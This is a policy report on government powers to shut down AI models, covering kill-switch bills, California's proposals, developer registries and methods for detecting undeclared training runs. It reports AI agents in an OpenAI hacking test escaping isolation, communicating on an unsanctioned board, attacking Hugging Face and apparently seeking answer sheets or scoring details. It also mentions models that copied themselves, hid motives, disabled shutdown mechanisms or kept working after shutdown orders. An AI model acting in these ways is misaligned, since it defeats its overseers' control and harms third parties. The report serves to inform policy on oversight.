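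The Hugging Face attack began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), citing Roll Call, reports that the breach used an unreleased OpenAI model.

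Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because of the exclusion for testing. The government could reasonably counter that the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment when they entered another company's systems. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the Act does not define, and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

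A second difficulty is that the model has not been released, and Broadband Breakfast reads the Act as covering only systems offered to third parties. This difficulty would disappear if one released model brought all of OpenAI's expensive models under the Act. It would also matter less if a released model had taken part in the attack, which Lieu's office attributes to GPT 5.6 Sol.

If the government overcame both obstacles, it could probably call the attack a loss of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees, saying in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that, by most accounts, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI did ask its agents to hack, but presumably not to hack Hugging Face. Semafor reported that the models were trying to get the test's answer sheets, while METR found that they seemed mainly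 to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI probably intended neither goal.

Better drafting would not have let the secretary act in time. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until days after the attack, so the secretary would not have known which company to order to stop.

The Act also fits the Fable dispute poorly. A user's jailbreak is not by itself one of the four kinds of incident, and Amazon's researchers seem to have found their jailbreak through testing. The secretary could have acted if a jailbreak had led to unintended conduct that caused enough deaths or damage, but nobody alleged in June that this had happened.

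The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the House's copy is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. That date casts doubt on Reason's description of the bill as a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The drafters seem to have had a misbehaving commercial product in mind, which would explain why the bill is so poorly suited to an escape from a laboratory test.

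### How much the fines would hurt

The Act sets a maximum fine of $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for a company that violates the emergency provisions. A full year at the higher rate comes to $7.3 billion, about a tenth of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue if a figure reported by Axios is right. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) attributes that figure to unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

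That comparison is only rough. Annual recurring revenue is usually a company's latest subscription income scaled up to a year, so it can differ from what the company earns over twelve months, and it is not profit. The fine is also a maximum, and CISA would have to hold a hearing before imposing it and would consider the company's good faith and past conduct. A company deciding whether to obey would probably be considering defying the order for days or weeks.

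Revenue of $70 billion a year is about $192 million a day. If the model that OpenAI had to switch off earned more than about a tenth of that, the company would make more from each day of defiance than it lost to the fine, before the cost of running the model. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A flat fine is weakest against the largest companies, which are also the most likely to have the strongest models. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this.

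Officials would easily notice if a public model stayed on, so deterrence would depend more on the size of the penalty than on the chance of detection. A company would risk more than fines, because CISA could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order compliance, and executives who defy a court risk punishment for contempt. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours while disputing the reasons for it, and an established American company would probably obey a shutdown order too. The fines may matter more for routine neglect, such as failing to maintain a shutdown switch.

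### The Senate and California

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

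Kennedy's approach gives officials little opportunity to abuse the switch, but it does nothing about a company that keeps a dangerous model running because its rivals are still running theirs.

California came close to requiring a shutdown switch in 2024. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to build one, submit to outside audits and accept clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Both houses of the legislature passed the bill over fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports. In 2025 he signed a compromise, SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require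 a switch.

After the attacks by AI agents in 2026, Newsom asked state agencies and a panel of four experts to reconsider. Their report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, state officials could order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Large developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

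The demonstration would fill a gap in the federal bill if the person judging it is independent. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The report suggests state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so companies would no longer choose their own.

The report also proposes limits on using AI to build AI, which would apply inside the laboratory before any release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the target as "recursive self-improvement", in which a model can design its own successor without human input. If a law used that wording, a developer might avoid the limit by having one person approve each step. Another recommendation, that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development,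 would be harder to evade, and the state could then cap that amount.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. The table shows how the June order and the three current proposals answer those questions.

| Measure | Who decides | What stops | When |
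|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to two named models; in practice, all customers' access | Immediately, on an undisclosed security concern |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Some or all use of one company's system | After a covered incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own model | When the company chooses |
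| California report | State officials | A dangerous model | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act |

None of the three proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce the bill. Paul's objection blocked only the fast route for Kennedy's bill.

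California's legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, but Governor Newsom will soon hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Congress might also restrict what the state can do. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding requirements for audits and incident reports. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would let stricter state laws stand.

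### Misuse, disruption and false assurance

Critics who fear political misuse can cite the June order against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein describes it as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The R Street Institute asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever somebody reports a vulnerability.

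A statute with named triggers and judicial review would be an improvement. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Lieu's bill partly does this, since any order must be proportionate to the incident and the secretary must explain it to Congress. But the bill defines loss of control broadly enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions. It also leaves export law unchanged, so an administration that wanted to avoid the new conditions could send another letter like the one in June.

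ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that governments should have the power to switch AI systems off. The campaign group says that a developer who noticed a serious problem in a competitor's system might need days to reach the right people, and that officials might have to stop several companies at once. The federal bill would not easily allow that, because it authorises an order to the company whose system was involved in an incident. Competitors with equally dangerous models could keep running them until they had incidents of their own.

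Shutting down a widely used model can also do harm. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the June order hurt the people who defend computer networks, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. To limit such damage, the federal bill includes milder measures and directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Moving customers to an earlier version would help only if that version didn't have the same fault. Hospitals and utilities would need a substitute they had tested before the emergency.

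An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory switch would be a security weakness. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the US government read protected messages. The comparison seems strained, because the bill gives officials no direct access to a company's systems, and companies that host their own models can already cut off access to them. Still, a criminal who stole an operator's credentials or forged a government order could do a lot of damage with a switch that stopped everything at once. Developers would need to restrict who can use the switch and verify each order without making the process too slow for an emergency.

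Thierer's main worry is that a legal minimum would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" and that companies would stop competing to be safer once they met it. The bill's supporters reply that no law now guarantees that the most powerful models have a working off switch, so even a modest minimum would be an improvement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that customers will trust controllable agents with more important work and that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to exceed the minimum.

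A working switch could also create false confidence in the model. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. The kind of demonstration California's report proposes might show only that the operator can stop a cooperative model, so a regulator would also need tests of the model itself.

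## Registries of developers and training runs

A government has to know which company is running a model before it can order that company to switch the model off. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

A registry would at least give officials a list of companies to contact. The table compares two registries that now exist in law, in the EU and New York, with China's filing system and a US reporting rule that President Trump revoked.

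| | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 (revoked) | New York's RAISE Act | China's filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Companies training or planning models above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters | Companies with revenue above $500 million that train models above 10^26 operations | Providers of public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
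| When | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will cross it | Continuously, including plans | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in New York, then at least every two years | Within ten working days of launch for algorithms; in practice before launch for generative AI |
| What they declare | The model, with any argument that it poses no systemic risk | Training plans, security, holders of the weights, safety test results, clusters | Company names, addresses, owners and contacts | The service, its algorithm and a self-assessment |
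| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | Commerce Department | A state office called DIGIT | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Penalty for silence | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | $1,000 a day, possibly with a larger civil penalty | Warnings, small fines or suspension |

The EU registers models, New York registers companies, and China registers services. Only the US executive order covered both planned training runs and the computers they would use.

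### Europe's duty to notify

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The Commission includes loss of control among these risks.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, so notice can come before training ends. DATUREX's *Recital 112* explains that developers can tell that a model will meet the threshold because they allocate computing power in advance.

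A provider may argue that the classification shouldn't apply to its model. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, or one that its provider did not report. For models that power agents, the Commission says that autonomy and the ability to use tools can be decisive.

The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't be sure that a model missing from the list was never declared.

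The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The 3% exceeds €15 million when turnover is above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk €1.5 billion. A fine that large threatens a developer much more than the flat daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act.

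So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers the office's "first tool of choice". The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and notes that the Commission didn't publicly identify who received the safety questions.

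In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission already knew who both companies were but still had to ask for this information, which shows that a registry can't supply it on its own.

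### New York's list of companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by labeling the last part of its training as something else.

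Only "large" frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what they must file: the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people officials can contact. They don't have to list any models, training runs or chips. DIGIT will publish the list of companies that have filed, without the contact details.

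Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Companies have until 1 January to register. A state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against a company that failed to do so, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On 17 November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

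The $1,000 daily penalty is about what a company at the revenue threshold takes in every minute. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for each later one. The registration statement may count as such a document, although National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the two penalties as separate. Even a small penalty may be enough to make an ordinary company register, because filing costs almost nothing and reveals little. The amount would matter more if the state began asking for information that companies wanted to hide.

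Some kinds of developer don't have to register. The Act defines a developer as a person or a non-governmental organisation, which seems to leave out state laboratories. A new company that has raised billions from investors but has few sales is also exempt. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the Act's main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so that clause sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report one.

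### Washington's revoked rule and China's filings

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure military supplies, to make companies report on their strongest models. They had to describe current and planned training, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that covered plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

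That history shows that a registry created by executive order may not last. A developer planning a two-year project couldn't count on its rivals still having to report at the end of it.

China's system began with recommendation algorithms in March 2022, and interim measures extended it to generative AI in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The technical standard for these services focuses on whether the training data is legal and whether the model produces forbidden content. The measures don't apply to a developer that offers no service to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and use a powerful model internally without filing under them.

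### One run, from chip order to release

Suppose an American company that sells AI services in Europe and New York orders 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model using 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes 72 days. It crosses the EU's threshold after a day and a half and New York's after two weeks.

Neither the EU nor New York requires the company to declare the chip order. The revoked American executive order would have required it to report the cluster, and under the proposed rule Commerce could have learned of the training run as much as six months before it started. Registering the chips would make the first notice even earlier.

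Under the EU's AI Act, if the company settles its plan a month before training starts, it should notify the AI Office about two weeks before training starts. If it claimed that it couldn't be sure until the model crossed the threshold, the notice would be due on the sixteenth day of training, with about a fifth of the training done. Both dates leave time to ask questions before the model is finished. But the Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market, so a company that planned to keep the model for its own research could argue that it didn't have to notify anyone.

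In New York, the run might not produce a new entry. If the company had already registered because of an earlier model, its names, owners and contacts would be the same. DIGIT might first learn of the new model from the summaries large developers must submit on the risks of using their models internally. Under current guidance, these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If staff started using the finished model on 2 January, the summary would be due on 30 April, nearly four months later. By then, the company could have used the model to help build its successor.

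New York law requires the company to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The company would need to file in China only if it offered the model to the public there, and the Cyberspace Administration could then delay the launch.

None of these authorities could easily stop the run. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model, require the company to reduce risks and keep the model off the European market. Those powers might persuade a company with many European customers to stop, but they wouldn't directly halt a run at a data centre in Texas. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to halt training, and the revoked American order only required reports.

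Under the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill on frontier models, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models. A registry that recorded training plans would help the secretary act in time, but it would help much less if the secretary first learned of a training run when the model was released.

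### An entry that says something about shutdown

Officials can't tell from the entries in these four systems whether a model accepts shutdown. The EU comes closest, because providers of systemic-risk models must manage risks from autonomy and loss of control, and their files could include shutdown tests. But the duty to notify depends mainly on the computing power used in training, and two models trained with the same amount can respond very differently to an order to stop.

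New York also requires large developers to explain how they handle the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. But if a model does so, the company may not have to report it. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It covers deception of the developer only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that openly ignored an order to stop and hurt nobody would probably fall outside both. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on programming tasks, most of the models that failed kept working in this way. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point because it counts sabotage of a lawful shutdown order even if no one is harmed.

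A registry could ask developers for a shutdown test result, but like any certificate, the result would apply only to the tested version of the model and the software around it. New York requires renewal every two years, which is often enough for a company's address but too seldom for a model that its developer keeps changing. A developer also might not count further training as a "material change" to the form, since the form doesn't mention the model.

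Demonstrating a shutdown switch to an inspector would be harder to fake than ticking a box on a registry form, and the result would be far more useful. For example, the entry might record that the company stopped 9,998 of 10,000 servers within 20 minutes and needed another hour to find the last two. Officials could use that record to judge how much time to allow in an emergency. The drill should include cloud partners and the company's internal copies, which a test of the public service would miss.

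The easiest addition to a registry would be a named officer with the authority to stop the model at any hour. New York's three contacts don't have this role, since their duty is to receive inquiries. An officer can't make a model obey, but the government would know whom to order, and the company wouldn't have to decide during an emergency who was in charge. If the law also made the officer liable for ignoring an order, he or she would have a personal reason to check beforehand that the shutdown switch works.

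A demonstrated shutdown switch seems the best place to start, because officials can repeat the demonstration without warning and nobody has to interpret a model's motives. Officials would still need the test result to judge the model itself.

### What officials can do with a list

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a registry so that governments would know about the large models companies were building. Even a list of companies and their phone numbers would have some use. If ten developers were able to run something like the July attack, an official could call them all within an hour and ask whether any of their agents were missing, though the companies could report only what their own monitoring had detected.

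Registration also makes some cases easier to prove. A prosecutor may need years of expert evidence to show that a company's precautions were inadequate, but can show much more easily that a registry entry is false or missing. New York can penalise a large developer for making misleading statements or failing to follow its published safety framework. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

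Outsiders can notice missing entries without searching a data centre. The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes how outside researchers looked for these summaries and found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published theirs.

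That worked because the models were already on the market. Outsiders can't easily tell when an unreleased model is missing from a public list, and its developer may be the one that officials most need to find. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, could help if an insider is willing to speak. Other ways of detecting an undeclared training run depend on tracking chips and electricity use.

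### Self-declaration, secrets and licences

The most serious objection is that a registry binds only the developers who report to it. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, makes this point about the AI Act, whose most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Otherwise, a developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used twice as much, and stay below the threshold on paper. The threshold can also become less effective as training methods improve, and the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says it is under review.

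This is a good reason to check entries against other evidence, but entries are still worth requiring, because an inspector who finds an undeclared cluster can prove a violation only if the law required someone to declare it.

Companies also worry about exposing secrets. A file listing training plans, security measures and the location of model weights would be valuable to thieves and foreign spies. New York's public list of company names reveals little sensitive information. The state exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law and limits which staff may see the summaries, though DIGIT may share them with other government bodies.

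Early notice of a training run is more sensitive, because publishing it would show rivals how close the race was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge often adds to the danger. A sensible compromise would keep the size and date of a planned run confidential but publish whether the company had filed on time and passed its shutdown drill.

The third objection is that a registry can turn into a licence. New York already forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The Act doesn't explicitly let DIGIT reject a complete statement, so the requirement is still closer to registration than to licensing. But DIGIT decides what the statement must contain, and could ask for more over time. In China, what the law calls a filing already works much like permission to launch.

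A licence would let an official enforce a shutdown rule without waiting for an incident, by withholding permission until the company had demonstrated its shutdown switch. The official could also withhold permission from a company the government disliked, which is what critics suspected when Commerce singled out Anthropic in June. A law could reduce that danger by listing the grounds for refusal, setting a deadline for the decision and letting the company appeal to a court.

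## Detecting a training run that nobody declared

A developer that keeps a training run off a registry still needs chips, a building, a lot of electricity and people who know what they are working on. Officials can look for all of these, which policy researchers call compute monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as being able to account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that they are not being used to train a dangerous model. Governments that could do this could be confident that nobody was secretly training one.

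Scher and Thiergart wrote for MIRI, whose later draft treaty would depend on such checks. They ask how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance, so they assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on hiding. A company that has to obey the government looking for it should be easier to catch.

### How many chips a run needs

An H100 running at roughly 40% of its maximum speed, as assumed earlier for the 72-day run, does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips working for 100 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes only 290 chips for the same period. The table also gives approximate chip counts for longer runs.

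| Size of run | Finished in 100 days | Finished in one year | Finished in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 chips | 80 chips | 16 chips |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 chips | 800 chips | 160 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 chips | 8,000 chips | 1,600 chips |

The smallest cluster worth registering depends on the limit and on how long officials think they would need to find a secret run. If the limit is 10^24 and they want any unregistered run to take at least a year, they have to register clusters of about 80 chips or more. With a limit of 10^25, they could start at about 800 chips. Scher and Thiergart mention registering any data centre that draws more than a megawatt, roughly 1,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 but only a month to reach 10^24.

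A single cluster of sixteen chips is hardly worth registering under either limit. But eighteen such clusters could reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days if dividing the work between them caused no loss of speed, so the law would have to add up all the chips that one developer owns or rents. A low cut-off would also cover universities and small companies that pose little danger, and it would have to fall as training methods improved.

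### Following chips from the factory

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips there and record their serial numbers, and each later holder would report when it sold or moved them. This registry would list an owner and an address for every new chip. Officials could also track the lithography machines that print the circuits. Scher and Thiergart think this tracking would probably prevent secret chip production for years.

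A chip registry shows the government how many chips exist, who last reported having them, and each company's customers and stock. CNAS (2025), the think tank that had earlier suggested licensing chips, proposed a modest first step in which exporters would notify the US Commerce Department of every export, re-export and change of ownership. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands.

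Officials could check a chip's location remotely by having a server at a known place send it a signal and time the reply. Satellite navigation won't work, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls. The server's signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 km away. A server in Singapore could rule out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, since ordinary network delays could be the cause.

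Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

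### Looking for the building

A large data centre is hard to hide. A site with 200,000 H100s draws about 200 megawatts, or one megawatt per 1,000 chips. Satellites can photograph its construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and officials can check the electricity grid for large unexplained users. These methods reveal little confidential information, because the buildings are already visible from above and the power company already knows its customers.

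Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite photographs are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and may not even distinguish it from other industrial buildings. They think detection might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Such a cluster draws about five megawatts and could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two months. The 290 chips needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP draw about as much power as a large supermarket. They would therefore rather track chips than search for buildings.

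### Counting and watching the chips

Once officials know about a site, they can send inspectors to count the chips and check the serial numbers against the registry, which needs no new technology. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits could show whether anyone was moving chips in or out. Scher and Thiergart point out that nuclear treaties have used similar joint monitoring.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how counting chips can help. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Without both an import record and a count, investigators couldn't have asked what explains the difference of about 50,000 chips. The difference doesn't prove that the company smuggled them, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

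In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that a US bill on chip tracking calls only for "periodic" audits. If the chips' owner knows when inspectors are coming, it can prepare for them. She wants random visits or very short notice.

Inspectors would learn the size and layout of each site. A company might accept that, but a state would be much more reluctant if the chips were on a military base. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres on military bases.

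### Checking what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors find every chip, they need evidence of what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. One approach is for the operator to log every job and try to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a large training run.

To hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, an operator would have to conceal about 290,000 chip-days. A site with 3,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available over 100 days, so inspectors could rule out a run of that size by verifying just over 3% of them. Although larger sites are easier to find, inspectors would have to verify just over 90% of the chip-days at a site with 30,000 chips, and about 99% at one with 300,000.

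Logs can be false, so inspectors could repeat some of the logged work. The operator would hand over the code and data needed to re-run a randomly chosen part of a job in a data centre that both sides trust, and inspectors would check whether the results match. At the site with 30,000 chips, an operator hiding a run of 10^25 operations would have to falsify nearly a tenth of the log. If re-running a false entry always exposed it, 30 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

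Scher and Thiergart think this could work in principle without showing inspectors the code, since the trusted centre could report only whether the logged job was genuine. But building a centre that both sides trust would be difficult, because each would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips. Establishing that trust might take years of joint work. If security failed, an operator's code and model weights could leak, and some governments might by then consider these as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

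Limits on a site's network connections expose much less. When many chips train one model, they must repeatedly exchange information about how to adjust its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 200 gigabytes, while a written answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions in text but would be very inefficient at joining a larger training run.

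Limiting the connection speed between groups of chips would prove that a group cannot take part in a large run, whatever its operator intends. Inspectors would need to check cables and network equipment but not read any code. A group of 128 chips could still reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in a little over seven months, though 10^25 would take about six years. A treaty that set its limit at 10^24 FLOP would therefore need smaller groups or another check. The slow connections might also prevent legitimate work with images or video, and newer training methods that exchange less information could make the connection limit less effective.

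Inspectors could also measure a chip's power use or network traffic to infer what kind of work it is doing. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns, but a developer willing to train more slowly could hide the difference. To make hiding it harder, inspectors could briefly read the code for an approved job while recording its power use, then compare later readings with that record.

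Finally, one design would put a small secure processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could log the chip's work, compare the chip's memory with the operator's declaration and send inspectors a signed report. It could also stop the chip from joining an unapproved cluster. This method could provide the strongest evidence of any of these methods while revealing only a yes-or-no answer. But both sides would have to trust the processor, because a hidden flaw could let one side fake its reports or read the other's secrets.

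### Insiders and intelligence

Every method so far depends on chips. An employee can report a secret project however few chips it uses, and can explain its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, partly because they have succeeded in other fields. As a hypothetical example, if 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. But people who work together share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent, and the true chance could be much lower, especially in a state that punishes whistleblowers severely.

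Spies can find sites and documents that nobody declared. But a government may withhold its evidence to protect an agent or a technique, and other states then have to take its word. A whistleblower's report can include trade secrets unrelated to the violation, so a good programme would limit who receives it.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rate feasibility as high if they know of no major technological obstacle, medium if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and low if the mechanism is politically intractable or technically very difficult. Their estimates of how long each mechanism would take to design and build assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

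*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades a longer list by technological readiness. A high grade means there is no technological hurdle, medium means practical use would take significant effort, and low means a working prototype or an important part of the definition is missing.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues | What it exposes |
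|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and owners | High, under 1 year | High | Customers and stock |
| Location signals from chips | High, 2–4 years | Low | Approximate location |
| Satellites and other intelligence | High, under 1 year for satellites | High | Little to satellites, possibly much to spies |
| Counting chips on site | High, under 1 year | High | Size and layout of the site |
| Network limits | Small changes to existing technology | High | Network equipment |
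| Re-running logged work | Needs a trusted data centre | Not listed | Code and weights if security fails |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Low | Little if it works, potentially everything if it doesn't |
| Whistleblowers | Likely to be effective | High | Whatever the insider knows |

The two ratings for location signals seem to conflict, even though Scher worked on both. The low rating is for versions that rely on secure hardware, and a simpler version has since made progress. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. CSET judges it the most practical option when combined with physical inspections. None of this shows that the method would hold up against a state that had the chips and years to work on them.

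Most detection methods that are ready now require people to enter buildings, and most of those that would avoid this or protect secrets better still need years of work. A government that wanted to start next year would therefore have to rely on physical access, which another state can refuse.

### What chip tracking would miss

Millions of AI chips were in use before anyone kept a central record. A registry could add new chips as they left the factory, but officials would have to find the older ones through declarations, sales records and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take more than a year of production for new chips with built-in controls to make up most of the world's computing power.

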